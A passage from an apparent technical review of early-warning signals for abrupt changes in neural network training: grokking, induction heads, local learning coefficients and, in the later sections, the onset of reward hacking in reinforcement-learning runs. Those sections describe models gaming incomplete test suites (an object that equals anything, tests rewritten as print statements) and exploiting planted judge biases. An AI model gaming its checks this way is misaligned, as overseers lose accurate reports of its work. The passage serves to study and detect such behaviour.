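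Truong and colleagues describe the exponent of 1.65 as consistent with critical slowing down, but their formula implies that the entropy falls faster as it nears the threshold. It falls more than four times as fast when it is 0.01 above the threshold as when it is 0.1 above. The formula also describes how fast the network drifts towards the threshold, whereas critical slowing down concerns how fast it recovers from a disturbance. The study did not measure the speed of recovery, or the variance or autocorrelation of the entropy over time.

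The falling entropy more likely shows the network building its new solution. Small transformers typically solve modular addition by representing numbers as waves. In five further runs, Truong and colleagues measured how closely the main directions of the representation matched such waves. The entropy fell as the match improved, with an average correlation of −0.82.

However, a network can reach low entropy without building the right solution. In a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without the transformer's attention mechanism, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. An alarm based on entropy would have been false in that run. The match with the waves stayed near 0.05, which would have revealed the error, but checking for waves requires knowing what the solution looks like.

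### Two other uses of "critical"

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, borrows a method from the physics of earthquakes and avalanches. A gradient has one number for each weight. The method copies these numbers, links the weights in a random network and lets the largest tenth of the numbers pass 30% of their value to their neighbours. Some neighbours then become large enough to pass on part of their own value, and so on. The total count of such events is the size of the avalanche. Repeating this for networks with different numbers of weights $N$ gives the dimension $D$ in

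$$s_{\max} \propto N^{D}$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the size of the largest avalanche. For transformers learning modular addition, $D$ was 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it. The largest network in the study had about 17 times as many weights as the smallest, so its largest avalanche was about 24 times as big before grokking and 14 times as big after. Random gradients give a $D$ of 1.

Wang presents $D$ as an early-warning signal because it separated the runs that grokked from those that did not 100 to 200 epochs before grokking (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At epoch 100, $D$ was about 1.02 in the runs that grokked and 1.75 in those that did not. But $D$ is calculated from a collection of networks of different sizes, so an engineer with a single run cannot calculate it. The crossing at 1 is also clear only when the runs are aligned by the time each one grokked, not when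 they are plotted against ordinary training time. The two groups also contained different ranges of network sizes, which could affect $D$ because it is calculated from size. "Critical" here refers to how avalanches grow with the size of the system, not to recovery.

*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) observed slowing down, but in the text that a model writes. The study measured how far into a text the share of proper nouns became steady. It varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. Once the model had trained for a few hundred steps, the share took longer to become steady at intermediate temperatures than at high or low ones. This slowing emerged at about the same stage of training as the transition, so it could not have served as a warning.

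### Losses that move together

The spectral heat capacity, which Howe credits to Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer, is meant to detect examples whose losses start to fluctuate together. The idea is that a new ability affects many examples at once, so their losses should rise and fall together as the network starts to acquire it, perhaps before any of them has dropped much.

To calculate it, an engineer chooses a fixed set of probe examples and records the loss on each one over a window of training steps. The covariance matrix of these losses shows how strongly each pair moves together. Its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_n$, give the variance along each independent pattern of joint movement. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues:

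$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\lambda_i - \bar\lambda)^2$$

Suppose the loss on each of four probe examples has a variance of 1. If the losses fluctuate independently, all four eigenvalues are 1 and the heat capacity is 0. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the heat capacity is 0.75. If all four losses are perfectly correlated, the heat capacity is 3.

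The theory behind the measure relies on the distinction in physics between second-order and first-order transitions. At a second-order transition, the system's minimum becomes flatter, so critical slowing down sets in and the heat capacity should rise. At a first-order transition, a second minimum becomes lower than the first. Neither has to flatten, so the system can jump without slowing down. At most, an observer can then detect the start of the jump, like the first ice crystal in supercooled water that is large enough to keep growing. In training, this would be when the network starts to move in a new direction but hasn't yet gone far enough to lower the loss.

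This argument holds for a system that noise carries into the other minimum soon after that minimum becomes the lower of the two. However, gradient descent follows only the local slope, so a network could stay in its current minimum until that minimum vanishes, even if a distant one is lower, like the lake in its clear state. Its recovery from disturbances would then slow before the minimum vanishes.

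In experiments, the heat capacity rose before known transitions in four settings: simple networks without nonlinear steps, grokking, the formation of induction heads (described below), and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a language model misbehave more widely. Howe points out that these experiments reported no lead time, false-alarm rate or comparison with simpler signals. The experimenters also chose settings where a transition was known to occur, which risks the prosecutor's fallacy.

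Two kinds of false alarm seem likely. A network that learns a skill gradually also lowers the loss on many examples together, which produces one large eigenvalue without any abrupt change. Noisier training could also raise a false alarm, because doubling the variance of every loss quadruples the heat capacity. In the example with correlations of 0.5, it would rise from 0.75 to 3, the same value that four perfectly correlated losses would give at the original variance. The test will also miss a new behaviour that does not affect the loss on any of the chosen probe examples.

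### Forecasting induction heads

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated text. If the name "Marta Ruiz" has appeared once and "Marta" appears again, the head locates the earlier "Marta" and predicts the word that followed it, "Ruiz". It relies on a simpler component in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, which adds to each token (a word or part of a word) information about the token just before it. The previous-token head usually forms first, so its formation is a candidate warning sign for the induction head.

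Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with many repeated passages, varying only the random starting point. The event occurred when the model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats, meaning it gave the correct token roughly seven times the probability it would have given without the repetition. The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10.

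The events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before all 30, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training steps before the event. It also ranked the runs from earliest to latest event with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match.

A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, with a correlation of 0.977. But its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the best threshold with hindsight. The threshold was detecting the change as it happened, so a correlation alone cannot show that a signal gives a warning. The model's first small gains at copying repeated text gave no useful warning either, because their timing barely correlated with the event's.

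Howe then used 15 of the runs to turn the alarm into a forecast of a 300-step range in which the event would occur. The event fell inside that range in all 15 remaining runs. This is a modest improvement over a simple guess, because the timing of the event did not differ much between runs. Always guessing step 6,525, without the alarm, would have been off by at most 875 steps.

For a blind test, Howe fixed in advance the rule that the event would come between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, then tested it on models not used to design it. The event fell in the predicted range in ten out of ten runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in nine out of ten with a different artificial language.

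### Runs in which the ability cannot form

Howe measured false alarms by training 15 models that could not develop induction heads. Ten were trained on text without repeated passages, so copying would not have improved their predictions. The other five had only one layer, and an induction head needs two. The alarm did not go off for any of the 15 models.

This result made the alarm look more reliable than the test had shown. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the ten models trained without repeated text, but it never did, because it had no other use in the artificial language. The test therefore included no run in which the precursor formed but the ability did not.

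Howe next designed a "trap" language in which knowing the previous token always helps to predict the next one, whether or not the text repeats. Ten models learned it under conditions that prevented induction heads from forming. The previous-token head formed anyway, and the alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. A precursor can evidently be necessary for an ability and still be a poor warning of it, if the precursor is also useful for something else.

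A combined rule solved the problem by raising an alarm only when, at the same evaluation, the previous-token score was high and the model had started to do slightly better on repeated text. It gave no false alarms in the ten trap runs or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. In ten trap-language runs where induction heads could form, it gave a median lead of 1,900 steps and ranked the events perfectly. The behavioural signal alone would not have been enough, because it went off too early in two of those ten runs.

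Across all the experiments, Howe counts 33 blocked runs and no false alarms from the appropriate rule. This is far more evidence than the other studies offer, but if the true false-alarm rate were 9%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 33 runs. Real training may also cause false alarms in ways that no experiment has tested.

### Changing the training settings

The delay of about 975 steps between alarm and event depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The ratio of the alarm step to the event step varied much less, with a median of 84% over 80 runs with various settings. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a predicted range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, the event fell within this range in all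 five runs.

The new rule is more general but less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts an event between steps 6,105 and 7,480. This range is more than four times as wide as the earlier one and covers most of the spread among the original 30 runs. An engineer who changes the settings still learns that an induction head will probably form, but only roughly when.

Howe found a similar problem with grokking in a separate analysis of 466 runs. In networks that classified images of handwritten digits, a forecaster combining several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps. It lost that lead in runs where the experimenter had altered training to control the overall size of the weights, because it had relied on that size to avoid false alarms. A simpler measurement of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms.

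In another group of these runs, on modular arithmetic, no method kept false alarms within the 5% limit. Networks that had built the right internal structure but could not generalise showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking.

A general alarm would have to work without anyone knowing which ability to expect. Howe tried a spectral probe that needed no labelled answers. In the first test, it gave a warning 34,200 steps ahead. In a follow-up test with criteria fixed beforehand, it raised false alarms in new runs where the network could not generalise. It had mostly been detecting the changes Howe made to the training to speed up or delay grokking. Spectral entropy and spectral heat capacity are different measurements, but neither has been tested this way.

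Results from larger models offer some support for the induction-head precursor. Howe examined saved checkpoints from three public families of language models and found no case of the ability appearing before the precursor. In one family, OLMo-2, the previous-token head was present after a billion tokens of training, but the ability was not. The next checkpoint that Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens, had both. Because the checkpoints are so far apart and there is only one run for each set of settings, these results can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs.

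Howe's forecasting experiments, reported in a single-author preprint, used two-layer networks, artificial languages and a single ability. The predictions made in advance are recorded in Howe's own public repository, not with an independent registry. Xu's and Wang's studies are also single-author preprints on small networks, so all three studies need replication by other groups.

A larger obstacle is that Howe knew which component to watch, because earlier researchers had worked out how induction heads function and that they depend on a previous-token head. For most abilities, nobody knows this. Developers of the largest models also usually train each one only once, and do not train matching versions in which a particular ability cannot form. They could train such versions at a smaller scale, but only for abilities they already have in mind.

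## The local learning coefficient compared with variance and autocorrelation

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the shape of the loss around all of a network's current weights, so, unlike Howe's best alarm, it does not require knowing which component to watch. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs. Like variance, the LLC responds when a minimum flattens, which makes it a possible early-warning signal.

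### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Suppose a network's weights are at a minimum of the loss, $w^*$. Some nearby settings of the weights are almost as good, with a loss within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume they fill. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent $\lambda$ that describes how this volume shrinks with the tolerance:

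$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The full definition allows for an extra logarithmic factor. With a single weight and a loss of $w^2$, the low-loss region has width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Dividing the tolerance $\epsilon$ by 100 shrinks the first region to a tenth of its width and the second to about a third.

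An ordinary bowl in $d$ dimensions has an LLC of $d/2$ however steep it is, because steepness affects only the constant $c$. Redundant weights lower the LLC. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derive exact values for a small network whose hidden units square their input. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged, so each unit has one redundant direction. With ten hidden units, each with 14 incoming and seven outgoing weights, a typical solution has an LLC of 100, compared with 105 if no weight were redundant.

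A solution with a low LLC, which researchers often call "simple", is simple only relative to the particular network. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model that can represent either the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, or a random lookup table. The lookup table has an LLC of 1/16 and the identity function 1/2, even though most people would call the identity function simpler.

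### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises when the weights wander near the checkpoint:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss while wandering} - \text{loss at } w^*\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples. The wandering follows a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

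1. Copy the weights from the checkpoint.
2. Draw a random batch of examples and calculate the gradient of its loss.
3. Move the copy slightly downhill, pull it slightly back towards $w^*$, and add a small random kick to every weight.
4. Record the loss, and repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Discard the readings from before the loss levelled off, and average the rest.

In symbols, each move is

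$$\Delta w = \frac{\delta}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla L(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big] + \text{kick}$$

where $\delta$ is both the step size and the variance of the kick, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull. With 10,000 examples, $n\beta$ is 1,086, so an average rise in the loss of 0.05 gives an estimated LLC of about 54.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, where the true coefficient is known, and found it accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. The true coefficient is unknown for most other networks, so they recommend comparing estimates between similar models rather than relying on a single number.

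### One flattening bowl, two measurements

A single weight with the loss $aw^2 + w^4$ shows how the LLC differs from variance. As $a$ slowly falls to zero, the minimum at $w = 0$ gets closer to losing stability. When the data make a feature more useful, the loss of the two-weight network described earlier has the same shape. The true LLC is 1/2 for every positive $a$, and 1/4 when $a$ is zero.

The table gives the values for $n\beta = 10{,}000$, which corresponds to about 117,000 examples. It assumes that the training run and the sampler have equally strong noise, and it leaves out the pull towards $w^*$.

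| $a$ | Return rate | Variance of $w$ | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0023 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.25 |

As $a$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold. With a measurement every 0.5 time units, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The estimated LLC barely changes, for the same reason that the average training loss was a poor signal earlier. More data would not help, because the estimate starts to fall only when $a$ is close to $1/\sqrt{n\beta}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows.

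The pull towards $w^*$ makes the estimate more sensitive to flattening. With the pull included, a direction of curvature $h$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

to the estimate. With $n\beta = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 200$, the contribution is 0.42 at a curvature of 1, 0.17 at 0.1 and zero in a flat direction. The estimate would therefore fall before the tipping point. But it adds up the contributions of every direction in the network, and a total in the tens or hundreds could easily hide a fall of 0.25 in one of them.

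The LLC has practical advantages over variance and autocorrelation. It needs only one checkpoint, whereas they are computed from fluctuations during the run, so an engineer has to choose a window and remove the trend. Changing the learning rate does not directly alter the LLC reading, but it can alter which solution the network finds. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLCs.

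### Why a jump between basins gives no warning

Singular learning theory also offers an explanation of sudden change. It describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. Each basin, meaning the region around one minimum, has a free energy, and the basin with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. For a basin with loss $L$ and coefficient $\lambda$,

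$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

With few examples, a simple basin can beat a more accurate one. As $n$ grows, the loss term grows faster than the complexity term, and the more accurate basin eventually wins. The two are equal at a critical sample size $n^*$, given by

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in } \lambda}{\text{difference in } L}$$

Zhongtian Chen and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that researchers at Anthropic had designed. Their version compresses six inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them, and its solutions form polygons when plotted. The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.0687, while the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The formula above gives a critical size of about 445 examples, or 601 with the constant terms it omits. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian probabilities,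 the hexagon overtook the pentagon at about 600 examples.

As this happens, the two basins keep the same losses and LLCs, and only the relative weight of the two terms changes. In an ordinary bowl-shaped basin, the variance of the weights is proportional to $1/n$, so it falls steadily as $n$ grows, before and after the switch. Neither basin flattens, so no return rate approaches zero. The theory therefore predicts a sudden change without critical slowing down, as at the first-order transitions described earlier.

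The variance between independent samples does rise near $n^*$, because some land in each basin. To see the equivalent in training, an engineer would need many parallel runs, and the variance would rise only because some runs had already changed.

The meaning of $n^*$ for an ordinary training run is also unclear. Grokking happens while the number of training examples is fixed, so a growing $n$ cannot trigger it. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat which basin is preferred and when gradient descent moves there as separate questions. If both basins are stable, the timing depends on the barrier between them, as in the chance escapes described earlier, and the basins' free energies do not determine the barrier's height.

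*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether the difference in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 small networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked. The delay was only weakly related to the difference in free energy, though in the expected direction. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected transitions, and he calls that result inconclusive. Even a strong relationship could not have been used to forecast grokking, because the calculation uses the LLC measured after grokking. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier itself as future work.

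### Stages in small networks

During ordinary training, the loss of the toy model of superposition stays on one plateau and then drops to the next. Each plateau corresponds to a different polygon, and the LLC rises at each drop. Chen and colleagues suggested that every such transition in training corresponds to a Bayesian one, but nobody has proved this.

Other researchers have found stages in small transformers. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC curves of small language models with when new language abilities appeared, and Liam Carroll and colleagues studied transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. Both groups reported transitions in which the LLC rose.

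The LLC changes in the opposite direction in grokking, which Cullen and colleagues describe as a move from a memorising basin with a higher LLC to a generalising basin with a lower one. The networks in the other studies moved to more accurate but more complex solutions, whereas a network that groks already fits its training data and moves to a simpler solution. An alarm that detects LLC changes in only one direction would therefore miss either grokking or the polygon transitions.

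### A mouse looking for cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's average reward and the highest average possible. They prove a similar free-energy formula, provided that no single episode can earn more than the best average reward from its starting position. This holds, for example, when the outcome of every move is certain.

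Their experiment uses a simulated mouse on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the sooner the mouse arrives, the larger the reward. In the main set of 25 runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly because there are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions.

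Most runs went through three phases, and the LLC rose rapidly at each transition as the regret fell:

| Phase | Behaviour of the mouse | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, taking the cheese if it can do so on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The averages are far apart, but the estimates vary widely around them. An estimate of 200 is within two standard deviations of the mean for both phase 2 and phase 3, so a single estimate may not be enough to tell which phase a run is in.

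Phase 2 is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in much of its training but differs from the one its designers intended. If training had stopped in phase 2, the mouse would have kept heading for the corner. In runs where the cheese was always in the corner, training gave the mouse no incentive to learn anything else.

The free-energy formula offers a possible explanation for how a simpler but flawed policy can persist. Suppose the corner policy's regret is 0.1 higher than the cheese policy's (an illustrative figure) and its LLC is 202.5 lower (the difference between the means in the table). A Bayesian learner would prefer the corner policy until it had seen about 20,000 episodes. If the difference in regret were only 0.05, it would take about 43,000. A flaw that reduces reward only slightly can therefore last a long time. Elliott and colleagues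 suggest that the same preference for simplicity may contribute to reward hacking, but they did not test this.

### Has the LLC ever given a warning?

The evidence so far shows the LLC changing along with transitions, not before them. Elliott and colleagues report that it rises rapidly at each transition, and Cullen and colleagues say that it tracks the onset of generalisation. Neither result shows a lead time under Howe's rules.

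The LLC seems likely to give false alarms. In every gridworld run, it gradually fell during phase 3 while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. An engineer watching for grokking, during which the LLC is also expected to fall, could mistake this decline for the start of a transition.

An alarm would also have to do better than simpler forecasts. Elliott and colleagues predicted the step at which the mouse moves from phase 1 to phase 2 from only two settings, the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and how strongly the reward favours quick arrival. Their formula, which does not use the LLC, gives about 990 training steps for the main set of runs. Its largest error across all the settings they fitted was 9.1%, but they measured this on the same runs they used to fit the formula and did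 not test it on new ones.

The timing of chance escapes varies too widely to fit such a regular pattern, so the move to phase 2 looks more like a slow departure from a saddle. If it is one, measuring growth along the right direction might give a warning that the LLC does not.

However, the LLC can reveal a change that does not show in behaviour. Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the policies of phases 2 and 3 are equally good and so have the same regret. The estimates were much noisier, but they still often spiked or changed slope at the transition between the two phases. A developer might use a similar measurement to detect internal changes in a model whose scores on a standard test had stayed the same.

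### Cost and reliability

Each gridworld estimate used five sampling chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step, for a total of 144 million episodes for one checkpoint. The 30,000 sampling steps are about 30 times the number of training steps the mouse needed to reach phase 2. With the same procedure, a language model trained by reinforcement learning would have to generate new responses at every sampling step, so frequent estimates during training would take a great deal of compute.

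*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a measure of local volume that takes less compute than the usual LLC estimators. It notes that those estimators need many passes through the data to converge, and calls their pull towards the checkpoint "ad-hoc".

The sampler's settings can also change the estimate. Lau and colleagues warn that taking too few steps, or steps that are too small, gives estimates that are too low, while steps that are too large give estimates that are too high or make the calculation fail. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the pull has to be weak enough for the sampler to cover the whole basin but strong enough to keep it from reaching neighbouring minima. Lau and colleagues recommend a strength between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong, while the gridworld study used 200, so LLC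 values from different studies are hard to compare.

Lakkapragada's experiments with polynomials probably show how large the error can be. The LLC of a polynomial model should be about half its number of coefficients, but his estimates were lower. He attributes this to the limited range of inputs, arguing that different polynomials can match over a short interval. But two different polynomials can't match everywhere on any interval, so limiting the range should not change the true LLC. More likely, changing some combinations of coefficients hardly affects the loss, and the sampler didn't explore these fully because it was pulled back toward its starting point or run too briefly.

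The LLC is also defined only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of a transition is usually not at one. If the loss falls in some direction, the sampler may find better weights than the ones it started from, and the estimate can become negative. In the formula with the pull, a direction with a curvature of −0.1 contributes −0.5. Elliott and colleagues treat a sampler that keeps improving on the starting policy as badly tuned. The improvement could also be informative, since it shows that a better solution is within reach of the current weights. This would need testing on both plateaus that end and plateaus that do not.

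A more basic problem than these practical ones is that the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is unproved. Under some conditions, noisy gradient descent behaves approximately like Bayesian sampling, which is why Cullen and colleagues consider the comparison useful. But Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for a low LLC is proved only for Bayesian learning, and Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship an open challenge. The gridworld staircases agree with the theory, which supports the link, but any account in which better policies need more complex networks would predict similar staircases.

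### Refined LLCs and susceptibilities

A refined LLC varies only some of the weights, such as those in one layer or one attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens). George Wang and colleagues used it in 2025 to track how a transformer's attention heads take on different roles during training. Holding the other weights fixed removes their contributions, which would make a small change in one component easier to see. But researchers have to either choose a component or estimate the LLC for all of them, which takes more compute and produces more false alarms.

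Susceptibilities are closer to the classic early-warning signals. In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a system responds to a small push. Garrett Baker and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2025 by calculating how sampled measurements of a component respond to a slight change in the training data.

The earlier bowl example shows why this might help. Adding a small term $-gw$ to the loss $aw^2$ tilts the bowl and moves the minimum by $g/(2a)$, so the response per unit of tilt is $1/(2a)$. When $a$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the response grows tenfold, as the variance does, while the LLC stays at 1/2. More generally, the response is proportional to how strongly the measured quantity and the push fluctuate together in the sampler. A susceptibility can reveal flattening that leaves the LLC unchanged, if the push acts along the weakening direction.

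George Wang and Daniel Murfet, in *Patterning* (2026), use susceptibilities to choose training data that encourage a network to develop one internal structure rather than another. Elliott and colleagues propose a version for reinforcement learning that would measure the response to a small change in the reward or the starting positions. An engineer could use it to test whether a policy was becoming more sensitive to changes in its reward. But an exploit that never appeared in the sampled episodes would not affect the measured response.

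## What reinforcement learning experiments show about the onset of proxy exploitation

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt gave agents flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training time, how finely the agents could control their actions and how noisy their observations were. More capable agents often earned a higher measured reward but a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. The researchers called these drops phase transitions and warned that such drops would make AI systems harder to monitor.

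Most of that comparison is between separately trained agents. A drop between a medium-sized network and a large one shows that size matters, but no single network went from one size to the other, so there is no time series in which to look for slowing. Several 2026 studies do follow individual runs step by step.

### Biases planted in a judge

Wang and colleagues added a known bonus to a judge's grades and found exploitation in six of eight combinations of task and rewarded feature. The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. They link this variation to an odds ratio, which compares how common the feature is in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. If 10% of poor responses contain self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 means that 5.6% of good ones do.

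| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that tended to accompany good answers took over earlier, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good answers. The rank correlation is −0.83, but with six runs, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

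The ratio can be 0.53 only if some responses contain self-praise, so the model was presumably already praising itself in the first 60 steps, more than 400 steps before the onset. The time it took to discover self-praise therefore explains little of the delay in these six runs, although a failure to discover it may explain the two runs in which exploitation never appeared. Anyone counting self-praising responses would have had hundreds of steps to notice them becoming more common.

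The speed of the spread seems to depend on how hard the feature is to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the output format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. The format was the only feature that spread slowly after onset, and changing the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast it spread. The bonus stayed constant within each run, so any condition drifting slowly towards a tipping point was inside the network.

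### Probing for knowledge of the tests

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a precursor to proxy exploitation in what the model had learned about its own reward. They trained a coding model with 14 billion weights on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its program passed in an incomplete suite with three known loopholes. In one loophole, the program returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. They measured true performance with a complete test suite that they did not use in the main training runs.

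At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of programs that exploit the loopholes. They asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and why the exploit worked. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of programs for which all three answers earned at least 4.

Averaged over runs, the score passed 0.35 near step 124. Exploitation reached 25% of responses and stayed there for a second evaluation near step 164, about 40 steps later. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold "descriptive", so they probably chose it after seeing the curves, but they report the same order of events for nearby thresholds.

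The model began using an exploit well before the alarm. In one example, it used the equality trick at step 40, and its reasoning described the result as a correct solution. By step 140, its reasoning stated that the program did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. The true pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%, so running the complete tests on a small sample of programs might have given a warning about as early as the probe did.

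Better evidence for the probe comes from 200 checkpoints saved before the onset. Beigi and colleagues grouped them by current exploit rate and by probe score, then looked up the exploit rate 20 steps later:

| Current exploit rate | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The probe score clearly gives information beyond the current exploit rate. It may add less beyond the recent trend in that rate, which the table omits. Of two checkpoints with a 4% exploit rate, one may have been at 4% for 30 steps while the other's rate has just doubled, and the probe score could partly reflect that difference. All the checkpoints also precede an onset, so they cannot show how often a high score is not followed by one.

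A later experiment suggests that this could happen often. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to the complete tests. Exploitation fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the probe score stayed near 0.73. Under Howe's rules, an alarm based on the score would have been false while the complete tests were in place. When the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, exploitation took only 22 steps to reach 25%. The score therefore seems to measure how ready the model is to exploit a loophole, which is useful but doesn't show when exploitation will start.

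A simpler explanation, the higher starting point, may also account for much of the fast return's speed. Exploitation rose from 3% to 25% in 22 steps, an increase in log-odds of about 0.11 per step. At that rate, it would have needed about 54 steps to reach 25% from 0.1%.

Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the network's internal activity that corresponded to the three kinds of knowledge. Signals along these directions appeared a few steps before the probe answers changed. But the directions came from a checkpoint at step 200, after exploitation was established, so nobody could have used them in a first run.

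### When honest solutions earn too little

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes the experiment that most resembles changing a lake's nutrient supply. Two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, were allowed to rewrite the function that tests their code. From the first training step, the models did so in many of their responses, but they wrote real checks, which their own programs failed. After about ten steps, they mostly went back to solving the problems. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. This happened with all five random seeds for both models.

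Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to exploitation because honest solutions earned too little. To test this, they capped the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update, with caps from 50 down to 10 out of 256 responses. Exploitation returned sooner under lower caps. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to exploitation, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and did return.

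The training method helps to explain why scarcity matters. All the 2026 experiments described so far use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each problem and compares them with one another. The weight of response $i$ in the update, called its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of reward in the group}}$$

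where $r_i$ is the response's reward. If the reward is 1 or 0 and a fraction $f$ of the group earns 1, every successful response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. Suppose one response in a group of 16 contains an exploit. If the other 15 fail, its advantage is 3.9. If half the group succeeds, its advantage is 1, and seven honest solutions receive the same reinforcement. If the whole group succeeds, nothing is reinforced. The same exploit therefore gets its largest boost on problems that the model cannot solve.

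The experimenter controls the cap, as they would control the nutrient supply in a lake experiment. But the cap stayed fixed within each run, so the results compare separate runs at five settings and do not show one run approaching a tipping point. The honest phase also lasted only about 15 steps in the main experiment, far too short for a rolling window.

Discovery may also have contributed, because the print statements were a new and more effective exploit. But a long wait for a rare first example seems unlikely, since such waits would have varied widely in length between the five seeds.

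### Onset times across 325 runs

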